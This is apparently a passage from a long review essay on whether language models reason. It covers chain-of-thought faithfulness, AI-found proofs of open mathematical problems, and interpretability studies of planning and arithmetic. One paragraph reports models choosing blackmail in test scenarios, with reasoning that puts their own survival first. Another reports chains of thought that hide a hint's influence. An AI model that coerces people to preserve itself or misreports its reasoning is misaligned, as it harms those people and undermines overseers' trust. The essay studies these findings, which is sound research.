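The trees were shallow, with an average depth of 1.0 to 3.5 moves depending on the model. An earlier study estimated that people playing the same game looked 4 to 6 moves ahead, with better players looking further. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but depth made no measurable difference once the researchers controlled for this. That comparison is fairly weak because there were so few models, and those that considered more first moves also tended to search deeper.

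The researchers then tested which parts of a tree predicted the move. They gave every position *s* a value *h*(*s*), a weighted count of features such as two or three pieces in a line, and fitted the weights to each model's choices. They combined these values through the tree with the formula

*V*(*s*) = (1 − γ)*h*(*s*) + γ × (best value among the positions that follow)

"Best" means the highest value when it is the model's turn and the lowest when it is the opponent's. A position with nothing written after it gets *h*(*s*). The formula makes first moves with higher values more likely. Suppose a model considers a move that lines up three pieces, then writes out a sequence of moves in which the opponent wins. The loss counts against the move if γ = 1, but only the position right after the move counts if γ = 0.

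The fitted γ was close to zero for all 13 models with enough data. When the shallow version (γ = 0) and the full-tree version (γ = 1) predicted different moves, the shallow version was right 1,236 times and the full-tree version 512 times. In the earlier study, a tree search predicted people's moves better than a shallow rule.

Chen and colleagues also deleted paragraphs from the chains of three models and had the models choose again:

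| Text removed | Share of moves that changed |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0.0–2.1% |
| The final decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| The final decision and everything about the most-discussed rejected move | 0.0–1.2% |
| The final decision and only the deeper lines about the chosen move | 2.5–4.5% |

So the written text does affect which move the model chooses, but the deeper lines have little effect when the rest of the text is present. Each test has a weakness. In the 140 checked chains, the annotator found 800 possible first moves but only 186 replies, so most first moves had no reply. The full-tree version therefore compares some moves after the opponent has answered with others before any answer, which may unfairly penalise the moves a model examined most closely. In the deletion test, the remaining paragraphs may include a conclusion that the model reached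 by writing the deeper lines. Despite these different weaknesses, both tests suggest that the models' choices depend mainly on shallow lines.

The shallow rule still takes some account of the future, because three opposing pieces in a row can mean a loss next turn. Models that gave more weight to such threats won more games. Chen and colleagues also suggest that it may be sensible to rely on shallow lines of play if a model's predictions become unreliable further ahead. The comparison with people is less exact, because the earlier study inferred people's search from their moves, while this one read the models' search from text.

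### Unfaithful text and missing reasoning

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes what led to the answer. A model can reason even when its text is unfaithful, although such text is often taken as a sign that no reasoning took place. In Brauer and colleagues' experiment, the model computed values on which its answer depended, but the dots did not describe them. In four-in-a-row, by contrast, models wrote out deep look-ahead that had little effect on their moves.

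Written steps can also help to produce an answer when they are unfaithful, meaning that they leave out something that influenced it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as that a professor favours a certain wrong answer. They picked 40 chains of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied the opening sentences of each into a prompt that contained no hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint had influenced many small choices in the reasoning, including how often the model reconsidered. For example, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had the hint.

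The motive a model states in its reasoning can be misleading. In the blackmail scenarios, some chains of thought contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing such sentences, and any later ones with the same meaning, hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) make a narrower claim in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* than its title suggests. They object to treating the tokens as showing users how a model reached its answer, but not to research into how the tokens help the model itself. They also argue that "aha" can't mark a sudden realisation, because the next forward pass differs only by that one extra token. The input does differ only by that token, but each pass also reads activations from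 earlier positions, and the experiment with dots found that these activations can hold results that don't appear in the text.

### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati thinks written steps help a model by jogging its memory. This is part of a hypothesis he calls "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the steps can help even if they don't form a valid argument. He told Quanta Magazine that describing each step before giving a solution would be much harder for a language model than guessing the solution. Training on mathematics and code would then work because a checker can reward whichever imitated steps end in a correct result. He expects models to fail beyond an "inference horizon" set by their training.

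The maze networks seem to have such a horizon. Valmeekam and colleagues trained one on searches of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, and it solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range. If it made mistakes at a constant rate per token, it would have solved about half of the mazes that needed 3,500 to 4,500 tokens, but it solved 35.0% in the lower half of that range and 16.2% in the upper half. On mazes that needed fewer than 1,000 tokens, the same assumption predicts about 92%, but it solved 72.8%. Its accuracy therefore depended on how close a problem was to the training lengths as well as on the number of chances to make a mistake. This was a small network trained only on mazes, so a leading language model may behave differently.

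Problems that need many dependent steps are the main difficulty for the hypothesis. A model has no stored answer to a new problem of this kind, and a long enough chain of steps is probably beyond a single forward pass. Writing out the path let models solve much deeper star graphs than answering directly did. Dots shouldn't be able to replace the written steps on such long problems, and Jia and Mu's results on hard arithmetic suggest that the values in the text matter.

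Kambhampati could reasonably reply that a model retrieves each step separately and then combines them, but retrieval of this kind differs much less from reasoning. If each retrieved step uses the result of the one before, and the results determine the answer, the remaining dispute is over whether the procedure works on unfamiliar problems.

Researchers could help settle whether written steps produce the answer by changing a written result and checking for the exact error that should follow. Suppose a model tracks five shuffled cups by writing down their order after every swap, and a researcher exchanges A and B in one of those lines. If the model computes from its text, the final order should also have A and B exchanged, with everything else correct. If the text only helps the model recall an answer, the answer should stay right or go wrong in some unrelated way. Jia and Mu's test is similar,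 but it counts any wrong final answer, not just the predicted one.

A model that retrieves one step at a time would pass that test, so the other experiment would have to vary familiarity. Researchers could invent operations that appear nowhere in a model's training data, explain them in the prompt, and compare them with familiar operations on problems that need the same number of steps. If the model relies on approximate retrieval, its accuracy should drop sharply with the invented operations, even when each is as simple as a familiar one. If it follows a general procedure, the drop should be small and shouldn't grow suddenly beyond the lengths seen in training. Researchers would have to be able to search the model's training data, which rules out most leading models.

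## Language models on open mathematical problems

A model that solves an altered puzzle may have been trained on something similar. Open problems largely remove that doubt because nobody has solved them, so the training data can't contain a full solution to copy, though it may contain parts of one.

Readers also don't have to trust the solver, because a mathematician can check a proof step by step, and so can a computer if the proof is in Lean, a language in which every step has to follow from axioms or earlier results. Some answers need very little checking. In July 2026, an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials that had been open since 1939. Mathematicians had verified it by the next morning, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026).

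A proof is also hard to get right by luck. A model can guess a numerical answer, but a proof has to include the intermediate results, and a single invalid step can ruin it.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. He conjectured that the maximum number grows only slightly faster than *n*, staying below *n*^(1+ε) for any ε > 0 once *n* is large enough. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved this by showing that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+ε) such pairs.

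OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose one, without special training in mathematics or extra software to search through proof strategies. The company tried it on a collection of Erdős's problems that included this one. One person ran the model and two others verified the proof (Computational Complexity, 2026). Nine mathematicians from outside the company then checked and simplified it. Their paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), says that the model produced the mathematics in one shot and that people later improved the presentation with Codex, another OpenAI model.

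The proof starts from Erdős's own arrangement, a square grid. Each grid point (*a*, *b*) corresponds to the number *a* + *b*i, where i² = −1. Some ordinary primes split into two factors among these numbers. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, and both lie at distance √65 from zero. Rotating and reflecting these gives every point well inside the grid 16 neighbours at that distance, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes the distance 1. Erdős's arrangement gains so little because another prime of this kind doubles the number of such neighbours but also lengthens the distance, so the grid has to be larger.

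The model's proof keeps the primes fixed and changes the number system. It uses a sequence of number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions with roots of polynomials. Each prime splits into more pairs of factors in the larger fields. If *t* primes split into *f* pairs each, there are 2^(*tf*) ways to take one factor from every pair. Not every combination corresponds to a number in the field, but the combinations fall into classes, and comparing those in the same class gives numbers of length exactly 1. The number of classes also grows with *f*, but with enough primes the ratio of combinations to classes grows exponentially.

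The last step projects a bounded block of each system onto the plane. This gives at most *B*^*f* points and at least ½(*cB*)^*f* unit distances, where *B* and *c* > 1 do not depend on *f*. As *f* grows, the limiting exponent is therefore at least 1 + log *c* / log *B*, which is greater than 1. Will Sawin, one of the nine, later showed that an exponent of 1.014 is possible.

Most parts of the argument already existed. Number theorists knew how to build infinite towers of fields in which chosen primes split completely and the other relevant quantities stay under control, and they had used these towers to construct error-correcting codes and dense sphere packings. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument about classes for another purpose. According to Alon and colleagues, a new ingredient was to let the size of the field grow without limit. This step connects the towers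 to Erdős's problem.

Experts had reasons not to try this generalisation, though it looks natural in hindsight. Sawin explains that the obvious generalisation, which uses one fixed field and more and more primes, only reproduces Erdős's result, so there was no sign that a different field would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited size. He had also thought of using growing fields, but found them "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

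### Hundreds of results from single prompts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They form 372 groups of results, and the model had received about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group covers one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems. It solved fewer, because some of the results are partial. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

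These results vary in how thoroughly they have been checked. According to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors, and estimated that each result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. Some results came with Lean proofs, but these still need tests of whether the code proves the theorem as stated and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard noted on 12 November that many of the October results had yet to go through these tests (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

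### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that the zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. This limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he and the company's model Claude had found.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of his and Claude's roles. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the work to the corresponding situation for primes. After that, he writes, "Claude began to leave me in awe". For a sum over primes up to *X*, for instance, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge's timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced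 on 6 October and ends on 16 November.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the argument. The difficult part uses theta lifts and other tools of modern number theory to put an upper bound on certain sums over primes. A zero to the right of the critical line would violate that bound, and the zeta function's symmetry then rules out nontrivial zeros on the left.

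Alpöge released only Lean code, about 17 million lines of it. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it the next day, after answering four questions:

- Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did.
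- Does it prove that exact statement? Two independent tools confirmed that it does.
- Is the proof valid? Lean's own checker and several independently written ones accepted it.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that it passed the same kinds of checks.

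### How much the human guidance explains

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, objects to the idea that AI alone proved the Riemann hypothesis. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he writes that a brilliant mathematician guided the work for months and that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have done it alone. An earlier attempt gives his view some support. In August, Anthropic asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. Claude didn't prove it but found a smaller new result about the zeta function, which mathematicians and Lean then checked. The comparison is loose because Alpöge could build on a later result, from October.

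Guidance can't explain the unit distance proof or most of the October results. People chose and stated those problems, but the model found the approach. Choosing the problem does matter. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine mathematicians, believes that a group with their expertise would have found the counterexample in a similar amount of time if asked to look for one, but nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. Her point makes the result less remarkable, but it is no reason to think the model worked it out in some lesser way.

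The mathematician Timothy Gowers, also one of the nine, proposes a way to measure how much a hint contributes. Suppose an expert could reconstruct a proof in time *t* after receiving *k* bits of hints. Without them, the expert could try all 2^*k* possibilities, so Gowers takes the difficulty to be roughly 2^*k* + *t*. For the unit distance problem, the hints might include "look for a counterexample" and a suggestion to try a sequence of growing fields. He suspects the full list would be fairly short, and much shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a related Erdős problem. By this measure, Alpöge gave Claude some valuable hints, while the May model received none, though its problem probably needed fewer.

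Marcus also stresses that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and Mathlib, which have no equivalent in fields such as medicine. This is a good reason to doubt that similar success will come quickly in other fields. It is a weaker argument about whether the models reason, because Lean only checks steps and doesn't propose them. The unit distance proof didn't depend on Lean, judging by what OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine.

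Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which he calls an amazing use of brute force. In the unit distance case, the model tried a great many approaches, which is the closest it came to brute force. But Arul Shankar, who read its chain of thought, reports that once it reached the crucial idea, it worked towards the proof quite methodically. Trying many approaches and then developing one of them is a kind of search, which is one way of reasoning.

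### Whether the model reasons as a person would

Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Shankar's description partly fits this, since he calls the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious. But the mathematicians also describe differences from human reasoning. Thomas Bloom credits AI with superhuman patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. Tsimerman thinks such systems can explore treacherous approaches for longer without getting overwhelmed. Most of the model's effort went into disproving a conjecture that nearly everyone believed.

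Even if a model's work resembles a mathematician's, that doesn't show that the model uses a similar process. Gowers sees no obvious sign in the chain of thought that the model explores possible hints less efficiently than people do, but he says a lot of additional thinking could lie behind each written step. OpenAI has published only a summary that two experts rewrote with Codex, so outsiders can't tell how much they tidied it.

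Bubeck made a more modest claim in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Kambhampati's idea of approximate retrieval could explain how the model found the known tools. It explains less convincingly how the model fitted them together, because the quantities in the proof have to balance and no earlier paper had balanced them for this problem.

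### Proofs that nobody can follow

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object to the Riemann proof on different grounds. They argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians should be able to understand, share and check a proof for themselves. They can't do that with seventeen million lines of code. Alpöge himself released the proof before he had mastered all the mathematics in it.

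The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage replies that an author once had to understand a proof to produce it, but that this is no longer so. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026) compares the proof to a book that Alpöge has found and that everyone can now try to read. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page draft guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI models, but it still reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

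De Toffoli and Duede's argument concerns what mathematicians want from a proof. It doesn't bear directly on whether Claude reasoned, since a valid chain of steps can be too long for anyone to follow. It also doesn't apply to the unit distance proof, which takes only a few pages once the reader knows some graduate-level number theory. But people can learn less about the model from a proof they can't understand. Mathematicians could separate the new ideas in the unit distance proof from the old ones because they understood it. For the Riemann proof, they can't yet say how much of the argument is new or how many hints it would have taken to find it.

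### Selected successes and missing records

Wood warns that the unit distance result doesn't show all the times an AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many Erdős problems the model tried. The October release is more informative because it includes a rough total of the problems tried. OpenAI published no results for about nine in ten of them.

Selecting correct proofs from many attempts can make an unreliable reasoner look dependable, but it can't plausibly turn random guesses into long proofs. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. An attempt succeeds 37% of the time, so a few attempts and a good checker are usually enough. If the model gets each step right 90% of the time, about one attempt in 38,000 succeeds.

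The Riemann hypothesis is less open to the charge that it was picked afterwards because it had turned out to be easy. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that people had often named it in advance as a test for AI. But it is also the case in which humans gave the most guidance.

The software around a model can also contribute to a result. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a program that ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the unit distance problem for 15 rounds without internet access, passing partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next. The resulting 22-page draft arrived at the same central construction as OpenAI's model, although the researchers ran the program after OpenAI's announcement and so knew which problem was worth trying. Such a success depends on both the program and the model, and the model might not manage it in a single attempt.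 OpenAI says its May model had no such software for searching through strategies.

These results rule out copying a complete answer, and they show that language models can produce long, valid arguments for unfamiliar problems. Such a model might still fail on an altered riddle, since a proof in one area is weak evidence of how widely the procedure behind it works. A finished proof also doesn't record how the model found it. According to a study that Torres also summarises, the Lean proof of OpenAI's September result on the equations of fluid flow didn't correspond to the written proof. Neither proof necessarily matches the computation inside the network.

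To find out which steps produced a proof, researchers would have to change parts of the model's original chain of thought and let it continue, as Bogdan and colleagues did with a much smaller model. They would need the raw text and the ability to restart the model from any point in it, and so far only the companies have both.

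## Reasoning inside language models without written steps

A chain of thought or a finished proof contains only what a model writes down. The experiments with filler dots found that activations can also hold intermediate values that never appear in the text. The best test of whether a model uses such a value is to replace it and check whether the answer changes to match. The answer shouldn't change this way if the model has memorised it.

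### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". It could have gone from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or Dallas and Austin could have appeared together so often in its training text that it needed no middle step.

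The researchers considered individual neurons too hard to interpret, so they trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP blocks with 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active on any input, and many respond to one recognisable concept. The researchers traced which active features strengthened which others, dropped the features that contributed little, and grouped the rest by hand. In the resulting diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for saying a capital to make the model more likely to answer "Austin".

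The imitation is imperfect, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the diagram on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for saying a capital. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened those for saying a capital but hardly affected the Texas features. Finally, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

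Haiku combined the new state with the rest of the question, which is good evidence that its answer depends on a middle step. If the new features had only made Californian words more likely, "Los Angeles" would have been just as natural an answer. Haiku used a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so it both worked out the answer and recalled it.

Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried with this method, and the cases they published are successes. Even in those cases, they think they captured only a small part of what the model did. The Dallas case therefore shows that a model can carry out such a chain in its activations, but not how often it does.

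### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise until the last word and only then look for a rhyme.

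When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it, dropping the comparison with a starving animal. When they suppressed the features for both words and added a "green" feature taken from another poem, "green" became a likely ending. Making the same change at other tokens did not affect the last word.

In a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. When the first line was about rain, injecting "green" produced "And all the world is wet and green". Injecting "rabbit" into the same poem produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent some of the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

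The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Haiku may have written the others without planning a word, or the 30 million features may not have included ones for the planned words. Writing towards a chosen word is look-ahead. Planning in the strict sense also requires evaluating where a sequence of words would lead, and the experiment doesn't test whether Haiku does this.

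### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say that a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a later word or idea that causes the model both to produce that word and to write something beforehand that makes the word fit. Being able to read a future word from a model's activations doesn't establish this. In their example, a probe could predict the later tokens of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but the model needs no plan to write them.

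One of their tests uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. The cases that need "an" are the informative ones, because a model can get the others right by always choosing "a", which is much more common.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. The two smallest always wrote "a", even when "an" was correct. The 4-billion model sometimes wrote "an" when it was needed and the 8-billion model did so more often, but only the 14-billion model did so more than 80% of the time.

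In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and activated other features that promote "an". Switching off such planning features made the models less likely to write "an" where they had got it right. Multiplying the features' activity by five made "an" much more likely where the models had failed, even in the medium-sized models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying the activity of random features didn't help. The medium-sized models therefore had the mechanism, but far fewer of the planning features were active on the sentences they got wrong.

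The model might instead treat "an accountant" as a single unit, so that choosing "an" involves no planning. Hanna and Ameisen address this objection by having models continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The next word has to be "is" because the number after it will be 1, and "is 1" is hardly a fixed phrase. Smaller models could do the subtraction but wrote things like "there are 1 dog". They either worked out the number too late or didn't use it to choose the verb.

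The Qwen-3 models planned much less when they wrote couplets. The largest rhymed about 60% of the time. In the larger models, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the intended final rhyme in about 40% of cases, but the words in between didn't lead up to the new rhyme. With the steering still on, the model was as likely to reach that rhyme from the original half-finished second line as from the one written under steering. These models seem to plan little of the ending when they start the line, then retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line as the end approaches.

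### Planning and improvising in smaller models

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Gemma's features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. Other features responded to the rhyme's sound and to the compulsion in "had to grab", and the researchers think these combined at the end to produce "habit". The rhyme works as well as Haiku's, so nobody could tell from the two lines alone that Haiku had planned its rhyme and Gemma had improvised.

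The researchers also tested Gemma on 60 short programming tasks that it could solve. They counted a feature as part of a plan only if it pointed to a later token and suppressing it changed the next token and the text in between, and removed the later token from the output. By this test, Gemma planned in some places and improvised in others, sometimes switching between the two from one token to the next.

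In one task, Gemma had to write a program that sorted pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1. When Gemma was about to write a comma, a feature for the "1" that would come later was already active. Suppressing this feature made Gemma close the bracket instead, and the program failed its tests. But this may have involved little planning, because the earliest such feature appeared at the word "sorted" in the network's first layer, where little computation has taken place. Gemma may simply have learned what tends to follow "sorted".

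The test can also miss real plans. A plan that first affects the text several words later would fail the test, because suppressing it wouldn't change the next token. Nainani and colleagues also excluded cases in which the later word already appeared in the prompt, since the model could have been copying it.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report planning in all 23 open models they tested, the smallest of which has 1 billion parameters. They changed the activations at one token, usually the last word of a couplet's first line, by adding the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the change, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

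The new rhyme is weak evidence of planning. The change may have made the model treat the first line as if it had ended with a different sound, and a model that improvises would then also end on "light". A better test was to delete the first line and the last word of the second, then have the model fill in the missing word. Every model chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have been leading towards it.

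This seems to conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's result for couplets, but the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering towards the new rhyme while they compared the half-finished lines, which could hide a small contribution from the words themselves. Maar and colleagues removed the influence of steering and tested only whether models beat chance. Both studies found that larger models plan more. So 14 billion parameters is best read as the size at which Qwen-3 models start to choose "an" reliably, not as a general threshold for planning.

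### Reading an agent's route

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for longer plans. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, move one step at a time through walled grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model saw the whole grid as text and reasoned in writing before it moved. They then trained a decoder, a small transformer, to predict the model's first ten moves from its activations at three tokens, taken just before or just after the written reasoning.

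The activations also contain a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. A decoder could use that map to find a route itself, and the researchers would then mistake its route for the agent's plan. To make this harder, they had the decoder predict all ten moves at once, so it couldn't use its guess for one move to work out the next. They also compared decoders with one, two and four layers. If the decoder were finding the route itself, more layers should have helped consistently, but the two-layer version did best overall.

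Before the written reasoning, the two-layer decoder predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time, the first five moves 7.3% of the time and the first seven 3.8% of the time. Random guessing would get 25%, 0.1% and 0.006%. After the reasoning, accuracy on the first move rose to 66.5%, but sequences of five or more moves became harder to decode. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning in text shifts what the activations encode from the wider route to the immediate choice.

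Random guessing is a weak baseline because routes contain straight stretches. A decoder that detected only that the goal was far to the right could easily beat 0.1% by guessing "right" five times. The four-layer decoder may also have done worse because it was trained on only 3,000 routes. The higher accuracy after reasoning is unsurprising, since the model may have just written down its next move.

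The study also lacks the causal evidence that the Dallas experiment provides. Changing the activations in a single layer at the decoded tokens didn't alter the agent's moves. The moves changed only when every layer was altered at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the move. So the activations contain some information about the route, but it isn't clear that the agent uses it. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, researchers could use the plans they decoded to steer the network's moves.

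### Adding with partial rules

Nikankin and colleagues also traced how the partial rules in Llama-3-8B produce an answer. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. From about the middle of the network, MLP neurons there build up the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for this, and the researchers matched 91% of them to simple rules, such as the result lying in a certain range or the first number being even.

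Together, rules like these can single out the right answer even though none of them computes it. For example, in 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron might respond to results between 150 and 180, another to results between 130 and 160, and a third to results ending in 8. Each neuron adds a point to every answer that fits its rule. The answer 158 gets three points, and the next-highest answers, such as 155, 168 and 138, get two.

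Because the rules overlap, losing one type does limited damage. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so a shortage of rules didn't cause the errors. Those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, the rules built up gradually during training, with no sign of the switch to a general procedure that occurred in the small modular-addition network.

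Lindsey and colleagues traced a more connected version in Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, giving 5 as the last digit of the sum. Another path estimates that the sum is near 92. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the answer is 95.

This method never carries a 1 from the units to the tens. The estimate determines the tens digit. It can be off by as much as 4 without changing the answer, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, its reply described the school method, including the carry.

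Haiku uses the same table entry in very different settings. In a list of academic references, it predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which means adding 36 to 1959. Replacing the entry for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9 changed its prediction from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

Llama's rules may also be organised by digit. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. If the model is computing 347 + 231 = 578 and researchers replace the activations of the units neurons with those from 261 + 512 = 773, the answer should become 573. In such tests on addition, Llama-3-8B gave exactly the predicted answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. On this account, a neuron that responds to results from 900 to 999 detects a 9 in the hundreds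 place, and one that responds to even results belongs to the units group.

Those sums involved no carries. Baeumel and colleagues also replaced the activations for the units digit with ones from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. The model's answer shifted mostly towards 572, which has the new last digit but not the carried 1, and much less towards 582, which has both. Carrying makes the columns of a sum depend on one another, and the model must handle it elsewhere, if it does so at all.

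Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that models estimate carries on a continuous scale. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add to 14 and the units to 11. Together they make 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds, so the carry is 1. When Qwen3-4B added three ten-digit numbers, its activations varied smoothly with this total. Its mistakes were typically off by one and clustered where the total was close to a whole number, because a small error there, such as 1.02 in place of 0.98, changes the carry. If this is right, the model computes an intermediate result for each digit, but only approximately. The evidence that it uses this estimate comes mainly from probes and the pattern of errors, so it is less direct than the evidence for Haiku's table entry.

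Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether a model's arithmetic rules depend on how a problem is written. Llama-3-8B got 96.9% of multiplications right when they appeared as Python code, 75.4% as symbols and 65.3% as word problems. A core set of neurons was important in all three formats. When the model failed on a problem in symbols but solved it in another format, the researchers copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions, while copying random neurons corrected almost none.

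Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share one mechanism, which sometimes ends up in the wrong state. The shared neurons support this, but the repair is weaker evidence than it seems, because the copied activations come from the second half of the network, where a probe can already read the answer. The researchers may have copied the answer instead of restoring the calculation.

### Whether combined rules count as reasoning

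A set of rules counts as reasoning only if some rules use the results of others, those results cause the answer, and the set as a whole works on unfamiliar cases. Being large and always right isn't enough, since a look-up table can be both.

The three-point tally for 226 − 68 fails this test because each rule supports its answers independently of the others. Much of what Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B looks similar, though some of the model's neurons pass information to later layers without directly promoting an answer. The digit groups that Baeumel and colleagues describe make the rules more orderly, but without carries, the digits still don't depend on one another.

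Haiku's addition is a better candidate. The table entry depends on features that have identified the last digits, the answer depends on both the entry and the estimate, and replacing the entry changes the answer as predicted. Even if a memorised table entry is itself a heuristic, the method can still be a procedure, just as long addition is a procedure although people memorise the sums of single digits. So Haiku's method counts as reasoning, though the chain is very short. The Dallas answer meets the same conditions despite the shortcut beside it, since Haiku has to find the state before it can find the capital. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) likewise allows that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model.

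The condition about unfamiliar cases is the least tested. Haiku's method, as it stands, can't extend to much longer numbers because it needs an estimate within 4 of the right sum. That means an accuracy of about 4% for 36 + 59, but about one part in a billion for two ten-digit numbers. A model that writes long answers digit by digit can avoid this by estimating one carry at a time, as Wen and colleagues think Qwen3-4B does, but it then risks a mistake whenever the sum of the lower digits is close to the threshold for a carry.

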